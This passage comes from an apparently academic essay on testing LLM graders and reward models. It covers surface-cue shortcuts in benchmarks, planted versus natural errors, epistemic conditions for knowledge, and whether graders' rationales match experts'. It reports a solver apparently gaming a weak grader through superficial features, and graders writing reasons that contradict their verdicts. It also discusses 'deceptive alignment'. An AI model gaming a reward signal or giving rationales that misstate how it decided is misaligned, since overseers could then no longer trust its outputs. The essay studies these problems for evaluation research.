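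A perfect grader's verdicts would be partly predictable too. If few responses meet demanding criteria and most meet easy ones, anyone who can recognise a demanding criterion can often guess the correct verdict. The classifier is a version of the base-rate grader with a separate base rate for each kind of criterion. Its success would count against the grader if it predicted the grader's verdicts much better than it predicted the correct ones. Bagaria and colleagues ran the two reversal experiments because they recognised that differences in difficulty could explain the result.

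### Surface cues that give away the label

Paired tests are useful only if a grader can't find the right answer from surface features alone. Chen and colleagues checked how well existing test sets meet this requirement by training simple classifiers on features such as length, counts of punctuation and digits, and short strings of characters. The classifiers had no access to the evidence or context needed to judge an answer. The table shows how often the best classifier picked the answer labeled as better in each set.

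| Test set | Source of the labels | Surface-only accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench | how the pair was built | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | how the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | how the pair was built | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | people's votes | 67.4% |

The builders of RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, tried to keep the better answer from being the longer one, because graders often prefer long answers. According to Chen and colleagues, they overcorrected. The better answer is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter one is right 59.7% of the time. A reward model biased towards short answers would score higher because of this correction.

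These cues change what a score means. Suppose a grader works out the right answer from the content in a share *k* of the pairs, and relies on surface cues with accuracy *q* in the rest. Its score is then

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *q*.

On a set without surface cues, *q* is 0.5, so a grader that scores 80% has a *k* of 60%. With RewardBench's *q* of 0.624, the same score gives a *k* of only 47%, and with MT-Bench's 0.674, only 39%. These figures assume that the cues work equally well on the pairs the grader can't solve, which may not be true. A score close to 100% would still be good evidence, because surface cues alone produce much lower scores.

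Graders gain the least from judging by style on RM-Bench, and Chen and colleagues recommend its design. It presents both right and wrong answers at three levels of style, so pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right answer has the more elaborate style in three of them, the wrong answer in three, and the styles match in three. A grader that always prefers elaborate answers gets the first three right and the next three wrong, and has to guess the rest, so it averages 50%.

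MT-Bench has the strongest surface cues, even though people voted on its answers and no construction procedure could have introduced the cues. Chen and colleagues suggest that either their account of where such cues come from is incomplete or people prefer answers partly for their length. If people do, the votes are a poor guide to correctness, and a grader that agrees with them may have learned the same preference.

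Whether a cue counts as superficial can depend on the criterion. When the only edit in a pair removes a hedge, a program that counted words such as "may" could identify the overclaiming sentence without using the evidence. Human readers had confirmed that these sentences went beyond the evidence, but the program would also have flagged a firm statement that the evidence supported. A tester could expose this by keeping the sentence and changing the evidence so that the firm version is sometimes correct, which is the same remedy as asking the house-number grader about 17 × 25.

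### Planted errors and natural errors

The other main threat is that errors written for a test may be easier or harder to detect than the errors solvers make. Suppose a tester changes the final line of the 17 × 24 solution from 408 to 418. The working still has 340 and 68, so the last addition is wrong. A solver who believes that 17 × 4 is 78 would also reach 418, but the addition, 340 + 78, would be right. A grader that only checks whether the lines are consistent with each other would reject the planted error and accept the natural one.

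Graders' accuracy can differ greatly even between two sets of planted errors. Li and colleagues took 200 questions for which GPT-4o had written wrong answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new wrong answers, with the same instructions and the same kinds of error. On invented facts, the seven graders' accuracy fell by 22 to 40 percentage points. A model had rated the two sets of errors as almost equally subtle, at 3.88 and 3.82 out of 5, so its ratings did not predict the drop. These figures come from only 50 questions per type of error, but every grader did worse on the new answers for every type.

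JudgeBench allows a rough comparison with natural errors, because one model wrote both answers in each pair and nobody planted the mistake. The seven graders averaged 61% of these pairs right in both answer orders, compared with 81% of Li and colleagues' planted-error pairs. Sonnet ranked first on planted errors, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on JudgeBench. JudgeBench has more mathematics, coding and difficult reasoning, so the questions could account for much of the gap. Still, a grader's score on planted errors was a poor estimate of its score on JudgeBench.

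Tests that use solvers' own answers need no planted errors, but they lack matched pairs. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), 16 small models judged two solvers' answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The judges also received the correct answer and, in mathematics, the reference solution where one existed. The best judge, Phi-4, was right in 89.55% of its 64,824 verdicts.

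Interpreting that figure requires the base rate of correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, one solver was right 95.45% of the time and the other 82.49%, so a grader that accepted every answer would have been right on about 89% of them. By the accuracy formula, a grader that was 95% accurate on such a mixture could have rejected anywhere from 55% to all of the wrong answers.

Laddha and colleagues' results also show how much the method matters. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, one of their judges, Qwen3-4B, was right 71% of the time when it had to answer within ten tokens and 95% of the time when it could reason at length. In mathematics, though, 8 of the 13 judges they tested both ways did better with the short limit. Testing a model under one limit and using it under another therefore means testing a different method from the one used. A majority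 vote of three of the best judges added only 0.06 percentage points, perhaps because they tended to miss the same errors.

Building pairs from a solver's own recorded mistakes, as suggested in the previous section, would keep the advantages of both approaches. For errors like 340 + 78, this means copying the whole chain of mistaken steps into the response, because changing only the final answer would create a contradiction that isn't in the solver's work.

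### Training a grader on pairs

Developers can also use pairs to train graders. They show a reward model a correct response and a matching wrong one, and adjust the model until it scores the correct response higher. Because the two responses are similar in length and style, the model should have to learn what makes one of them wrong. Chen and colleagues discuss work by Park and others on graders that judge text about images. Park's team built minimally edited responses containing perceptual errors, which a grader had failed to penalize, and used reward modelling to correct this failure.

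If a language model writes every wrong response by editing a correct one, a reward model may get the training pairs right by learning to detect traces of editing instead of errors. One set in Chen and colleagues' comparison, which some of the same researchers had built, is an extreme case. Its labels depend entirely on how each response was produced, and the surface-only classifier picked the preferred response in 99.6% of pairs. Using the evidence would barely improve a reward model's accuracy when training on that set.

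Pairs from a different source might reveal the problem, whereas new pairs from the same source would carry the same signature. Chen and colleagues trained surface-only classifiers on one public set and tested them on another in the two cases where the labels were compatible. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers' agreement with the labels was only 0.157 and 0.109, far below their agreement on the set they had trained on. Much of what they had learned was specific to one set. A reward model that had learned an edit signature should likewise lose much of its advantage on errors from another generator, from people or from the solver itself.

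Developers can also make the editing signature useless during training by having the editor insert an error into a correct response in half of the pairs and repair a wrong response in the other half. A grader that rejected whatever looked edited would get every pair right if every edit inserted an error, but only half of the pairs right in the mixed set.

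## Correct verdicts given for the wrong reasons

A verdict can be both sensitive and safe without owing anything to the grader's skill. Duncan Pritchard gives an example in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (2012). Temp checks the temperature of a room on a broken thermometer whose reading drifts at random. But a hidden helper controls the heating and, whenever Temp looks, brings the room to whatever temperature the thermometer shows. Temp reads 20 °C and correctly believes the room is at 20 °C.

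Temp's belief is true, and it is safe because the helper would have matched the room to any other reading too. It is also sensitive, because if the room had not been at 20 °C, the most likely reason would have been that the thermometer showed something else, and Temp would have believed that instead. Yet he doesn't seem to know the temperature, because the helper adjusts the room to match his beliefs, which should instead depend on the room's temperature.

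Suppose a fault makes a grader draw up a random list of verdicts each morning, before any work arrives. A helper sees the list and alters the pupils' responses before they reach the grader, correcting those it will accept and putting errors into those it will reject. One corrected response ends in 408, and the grader accepts it without reading any of its digits. The grader could not easily have accepted a wrong response, because the helper would have corrected it. If the response had been wrong, the list would have had "reject" against it, and the grader would have rejected it. The acceptance is also adherent, since the grader accepts every correct response it receives.

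If we suppose the helper is careful enough, the closest case with a wrong response is one where the random list was different, since the list could easily have varied. If the response had instead been wrong because the helper made a mistake, the grader would still have accepted it, but that case is more remote.

A paired test would show that this grader is unreliable. If a tester submits 408 and 418 and lets nobody alter them, the grader accepts each about half the time. The tester decides which response is correct, so the verdict can't influence which one is. In this respect, a paired test is stricter than the sensitivity and safety conditions.

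Something like the helper can appear in real tests when the people who supply the reference verdicts have seen the grader's verdicts. Li and colleagues had a person check 120 labels a model had assigned, and the person agreed with 91.7% of them. The person could see the model's labels, so Li and colleagues treat their agreement statistic as an upper bound.

### Ability and explanation

Pritchard's solution is to add an ability condition. He says someone knows a claim if her belief is true and safe, and this success is due to a significant degree to her cognitive abilities. Temp can read a dial, but his belief is safe because of the helper. The recomputing grader's acceptance of 408 is safe because the grader does the multiplication, while the random grader's is safe only because of the helper. The condition also excludes the accept-all grader behind its filter. Hirvelä's competence requirement,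 which excluded the house-number grader, works in much the same way.

It is unclear how much of the success has to be the believer's own. Jennifer Lackey described a visitor who arrives at Chicago's railway station, asks the first adult he sees for directions to a famous tower, and gets accurate ones. He seems to know the way, although his success is due almost entirely to the passer-by's knowledge. A condition strict enough to exclude Temp, who at least reads his thermometer correctly, seems to exclude the visitor too. A grader that compares answers with a teacher's key is like the visitor. Its verdicts are good mainly because the teacher can multiply, and few people would consider that a fault in the grader.

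Tomas Bogardus and Will Perrin propose a different account, often called explanationism, in *Knowledge Is Believing Something Because It's True*. On this account, Temp lacks knowledge because the explanation is reversed, and the room is at 20 °C because of what the thermometer shows. The random grader fails for the same reason, since the response is correct because the grader was going to accept it. This account needs no separate safety condition, so it can also count Smith as knowing the time from the accurate clock that was about to freeze.

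Ernie's rubbish is a problem for the requirement that a belief be held because it is true. Ernie doesn't believe the bag is in the basement because it is there, since he would believe it even if the bag had snagged. A defender could widen "because" to allow a common cause, as Alvin Goldman's causal theory of knowledge did in 1967. Ernie dropped the bag, which explains both where it is and why he believes it is there. But the wider version also counts the layout grader as knowing that an answer is right when it marks careful pupils. A pupil's care explains both why her answer is right and why her page is tidy, and the grader accepts the answer because the page is tidy. Anyone who thinks that this grader doesn't know the answer is right will find the wider version too permissive.

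Both accounts make knowledge depend on how the grader reached its verdict. Many graders now write out their reasons, which look like direct evidence of how they reached it.

### Comparing a grader's reasons with a person's

Wang and colleagues, whose advertisement example appeared earlier, devised a measure called rationale consistency. They started from a public set of comparisons in which experts said which of two responses was better and why. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points and dropped vague ones, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven points. Each grader then listed five reasons before giving its verdict. Another model matched the grader's reasons to the expert's, pairing each reason with at most one other so that a single broad remark couldn't count several times. Each match received a score between 0 and 1.

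For each comparison, the score is the total for the best possible matching divided by the number of points the expert made. Rationale consistency is the average of these scores. In the advertisement example, the expert made four points. OpenAI's o3 matched three of them, including the character limit, and scored 75%. The smaller o3-mini chose the same response but matched none of the points.

Among the 19 models, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash likewise fell well below Gemini 3 Pro in rationale consistency, and even the best models reached only about 40%. Some of that shortfall is due to the format, because a grader with five reasons can't match all of an expert's six or seven points, but the limit was the same for every model. Replacing the model that did the matching hardly changed the scores.

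Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured the gap from the other side. They define spurious correctness as the share of a grader's correct verdicts whose rationale misses the decisive reasons in a reference rationale:

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a mismatched rationale / all correct verdicts.

The table gives results for some of their graders on the same source of expert comparisons that Wang and colleagues used.

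| Grader | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B were almost equally accurate, but GPT-OSS-120B's rationales missed the decisive reasons more than three times as often. Lai and colleagues report that graders do better when they reason at length first. That was true of GPT-5 and Claude, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse in its thinking mode on all three test sets.

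These rates depend heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference rationales and also judged whether the graders' rationales matched them. Unsurprisingly, its own rate was the lowest, at 5.6%. On two of the three test sets, it was given only the preferred answer and had to explain why it was better, so those references were themselves justifications of a verdict fixed in advance. Lai and colleagues compared its matching decisions with people's on 53 cases and found good agreement.

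When an error has been planted, there is less doubt about the right reason for a verdict. Li and colleagues had a separate model check whether the rationales for correct verdicts identified the error. On their hard subset, made up of pairs that at least one grader had got wrong, 44.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's rationales identified it, compared with 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The intervals overlap (11 to 78% for Flash, 50 to 100% for Pro), and Li and colleagues call the measure exploratory. Flash's score and both ends of its interval are close to multiples of one ninth, so they may come from only nine rationales.

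A grader can also give supporting rationales for most of its correct verdicts while getting few verdicts right. GPT-4o-mini's rationales identified the error for 75% of the correct verdicts checked, but Li and colleagues estimate that it gave a correct verdict with a supporting rationale on only 20.3% of the subset, because it was seldom right.

### Different reasons that may both be good

A mismatch between a grader's reason and an expert's doesn't necessarily mean that the grader's reason was bad. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared language models with clinicians who had looked for dangerous omissions in medical chatbots' answers. When both judged an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one case, the clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The model's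 reason was that the answer didn't explain when to seek help or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

"This answer is incomplete" is true if anything important is missing. An answer can be incomplete in many ways, and two competent readers may notice different omissions, so they could both be right while giving different reasons. Low agreement on reasons is therefore weaker evidence against a grader here than in arithmetic, where a solution may contain only one error.

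The models' verdicts are more concerning. In one set of answers, 34% were incomplete. GPT-5 Mini, using a five-point scale, flagged 93% of the incomplete answers, but only 35% of the answers it flagged were incomplete, so it must also have flagged about 89% of the complete ones. When it correctly called an answer incomplete, it would probably have said the same of a complete answer, so its verdicts were insensitive regardless of how good its reasons were.

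Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with mismatched reasons "deceptive alignment". Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced that term in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) with a much narrower meaning. They used it for a model that has a different goal from the one its developers are training it for, and that behaves well during training so that its goal won't be changed. A low rationale consistency score is not evidence of a hidden goal or a plan to behave differently later.

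A correct verdict whose stated reasons don't match an expert's has several ordinary explanations. Superficial features may have produced the verdict, the content may have produced it without appearing in the stated reasons, or the grader may have had a good reason that the expert didn't mention. Only in the first case is the grader right for the wrong reasons, so even the name "spurious correctness" assumes more than a mismatch establishes. "Unmatched rationale" would be more accurate. The name matters because someone who thinks a grader is deceptive will look for hidden motives when the remedy may be to make it count characters.

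### Training graders on their reasons

When developers train graders that write rationales, they usually reward only correct verdicts. Wang and colleagues compared this with a reward that multiplies a verdict score by a score for the reasons, so a grader earns nothing if its verdict is wrong or if none of its reasons match. Lai and colleagues used a similar reward. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained graders that list criteria, judge the two responses on each, and then give an overall verdict. They rewarded judgments on single criteria that agreed with those of a separate model, which saw one criterion at a time and never saw the overall verdict.

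The table shows how well the reasons matched the references before and after training. The measures differ between rows, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Study | Measure | Before | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | rationale consistency | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Lai and colleagues (14B model) | correct verdicts with a matching rationale | 60.0% | 53.1% | 70.8% |
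| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | consistency with human reasons | 30.2% | 27.4% | 35.3% |

In all three rows, rewarding only the verdicts made the reasons worse. In the third study, the share of correct overall verdicts rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, while the share of correct judgments on single criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues found that the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Lai and colleagues' 8B model was an exception, improving very slightly on the same measure.

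Rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts. Wang and colleagues' larger model scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% for the same model trained on verdicts alone. RM-Bench varies style independently of correctness, so the gain on that benchmark is some evidence that the verdicts depended more on content. But the grader trained on reasons also received more information about each comparison, which could have improved its verdicts even if they didn't depend on the reasons it wrote.

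When Wang and colleagues rewarded the grader only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted them. A model can evidently learn to write reasons that match an expert's without basing its verdict on them.

Developers care most about how a grader affects the solver trained against it. Lai and colleagues trained the same solver separately with two graders of nearly equal accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The solver's reward rose steadily with both. Its results on other tests kept improving under Qwen3-14B but collapsed under RRM-32B, which had more spurious correctness. The solver may have learned to produce superficial features that RRM-32B rewarded, although other differences between the graders could also explain the collapse.

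A better-controlled comparison changed only how the graders were trained. The solver averaged 53.9 on eight tests before training. It averaged 59.4 after training with a 14B grader trained on verdicts alone, and 61.7 with one trained on both verdicts and reasons. With 8B graders, the averages were 57.6 and 59.7.

Lai and colleagues found that the solver's average correlated much more strongly with the share of verdicts that were correct and had a matching rationale (0.92 to 0.96) than with accuracy (0.22 to 0.38). However, they tried only a handful of graders, and one was an exception to the pattern. Training the 14B grader on verdicts alone lowered that share from 44.5% to 40.1% on the expert comparisons, yet the solver trained against it did slightly better than one trained against the original grader.

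### What a grader writes and what moves its verdict

A rationale can justify a verdict well and still be a false account of how the grader reached it. Suppose that whenever the layout grader accepts a response, a second program writes out a multiplication that supports the verdict. For 408, it writes "340 + 68 = 408", which is true and is what a teacher would want to read, but the grader accepted the response because the page was tidy.

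| | Sensitive verdict | Insensitive verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Good rationale** | Recomputing grader that writes "340 + 68 = 408" | Layout grader with the attached program |
| **Poor rationale** | Recomputing grader that writes "clear and well organised" | Layout grader that writes "clear and well organised" |

The recomputing grader in the bottom row found the right answer by multiplying, and only its explanation is faulty. The layout grader beside it justifies its verdict just as poorly but describes its method accurately, so its rationale is more useful to someone investigating the grader than the attached program's correct arithmetic.

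Checking whether a rationale is coherent doesn't help to distinguish these cases. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad et al., 2026) collected people's preferences for 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and compared them with the verdicts and rationales of 12 language models. In one part of the study, people read rationales without seeing the responses and said which verdict each one supported. When the model's verdict was wrong, its rationale supported that verdict 87% of the time and the correct one 2% of the time. On a larger set, an automatic measure found that rationales supported the wrong verdict less often, 65.8% of the time. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from one annotator's preference, which a second person had reviewed, so some of these verdicts may have been defensible.

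Because of the 87% figure, a rationale that supports its verdict is only weak evidence that the verdict is correct. Suppose 60% of a grader's verdicts are correct, and the rationales support all of the correct verdicts and 87% of the wrong ones. Learning that a rationale supports its verdict then raises the chance that the verdict is correct only from 60% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.87), or about 63%. The content of the rationales was more informative. By another automatic measure, rationales for wrong verdicts covered 21 to 23% of the human annotators' reasoning, compared with 36 to 39% for correct verdicts.

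Writing a rationale can still affect the verdict that follows it. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), language models applied written rules to Korean customer-support conversations. When they had to write a rationale first, agreement between models from different companies rose from 0.55 to 0.64 with rules in Korean and from 0.71 to 0.78 with rules in English, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But models can agree more without being more accurate. Mikhailov and colleagues found that asking for rationales slightly improved the match with human preferences when a model judged five criteria together, and slightly worsened it when the model judged each one separately. A tester should therefore test the model in the form people will use, as with a limit on reasoning length.

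### When the rationale and the paired test disagree

Suppose a grader accepts a solution ending in 408 and gives a flawless explanation, but also accepts the same solution with the last line changed to 418. If 418 is the mistake the solver would most easily have made, the altered solution is the case that sensitivity is about, and the grader has failed it. The explanation for 408 can't outweigh that failure, because a grader could write the same explanation whether or not it had done the addition.

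Training strengthens the case for relying on the paired test rather than on the grader's rationales. Once developers reward a grader for rationales that match an expert's, a good match partly measures how well the grader has learned to imitate expert rationales. Developers can also train the grader on pairs, but a tester can always make new pairs with errors the grader has never seen.

Suppose a grader rejects every wrong counterpart in a test but explains its rejections by calling the work poorly organised. This rationale suggests that the grader may be penalising traces of editing instead of errors. If the grader still accepts correct responses after correctness-preserving edits, its verdicts are better than its explanations. A user who only needs verdicts can then rely on it for errors of the kinds tested, but a pupil who needs to know what she did wrong can't rely on its explanations.

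The case for using rationales is stronger where pairs are hard to build. Removing one warning from a long medical answer may not make it incomplete, so clinicians have to decide whether it does. They can often check more quickly whether an omission the grader reports is real and dangerous. If it is, they have confirmed for themselves that the answer is incomplete, and it doesn't matter what produced the grader's verdict. Rationales help less when the grader accepts an answer, because a list of what the answer got right doesn't show that nothing is missing.

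Lai and colleagues found that matching rationales predicted the solver's later performance much better than accuracy did, but they measured accuracy on ordinary comparisons, where the two responses could differ in many ways. They didn't compare rationales with minimal pairs, so *R*, the share of accepted responses whose wrong counterparts the grader rejects, might have predicted the solver's performance as well as matching rationales did.

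The paired test should normally outweigh the grader's rationale in deciding whether a verdict is sensitive to the errors the test covers. The rationale is most useful for choosing which errors to cover next. If a grader writes that it accepted a solution because 17 × 4 is 68, the tester can change that step to 17 × 4 = 78, carry the mistake through to 418, and submit the solution again. If the grader still accepts it, its verdict did not depend on the reason it gave.
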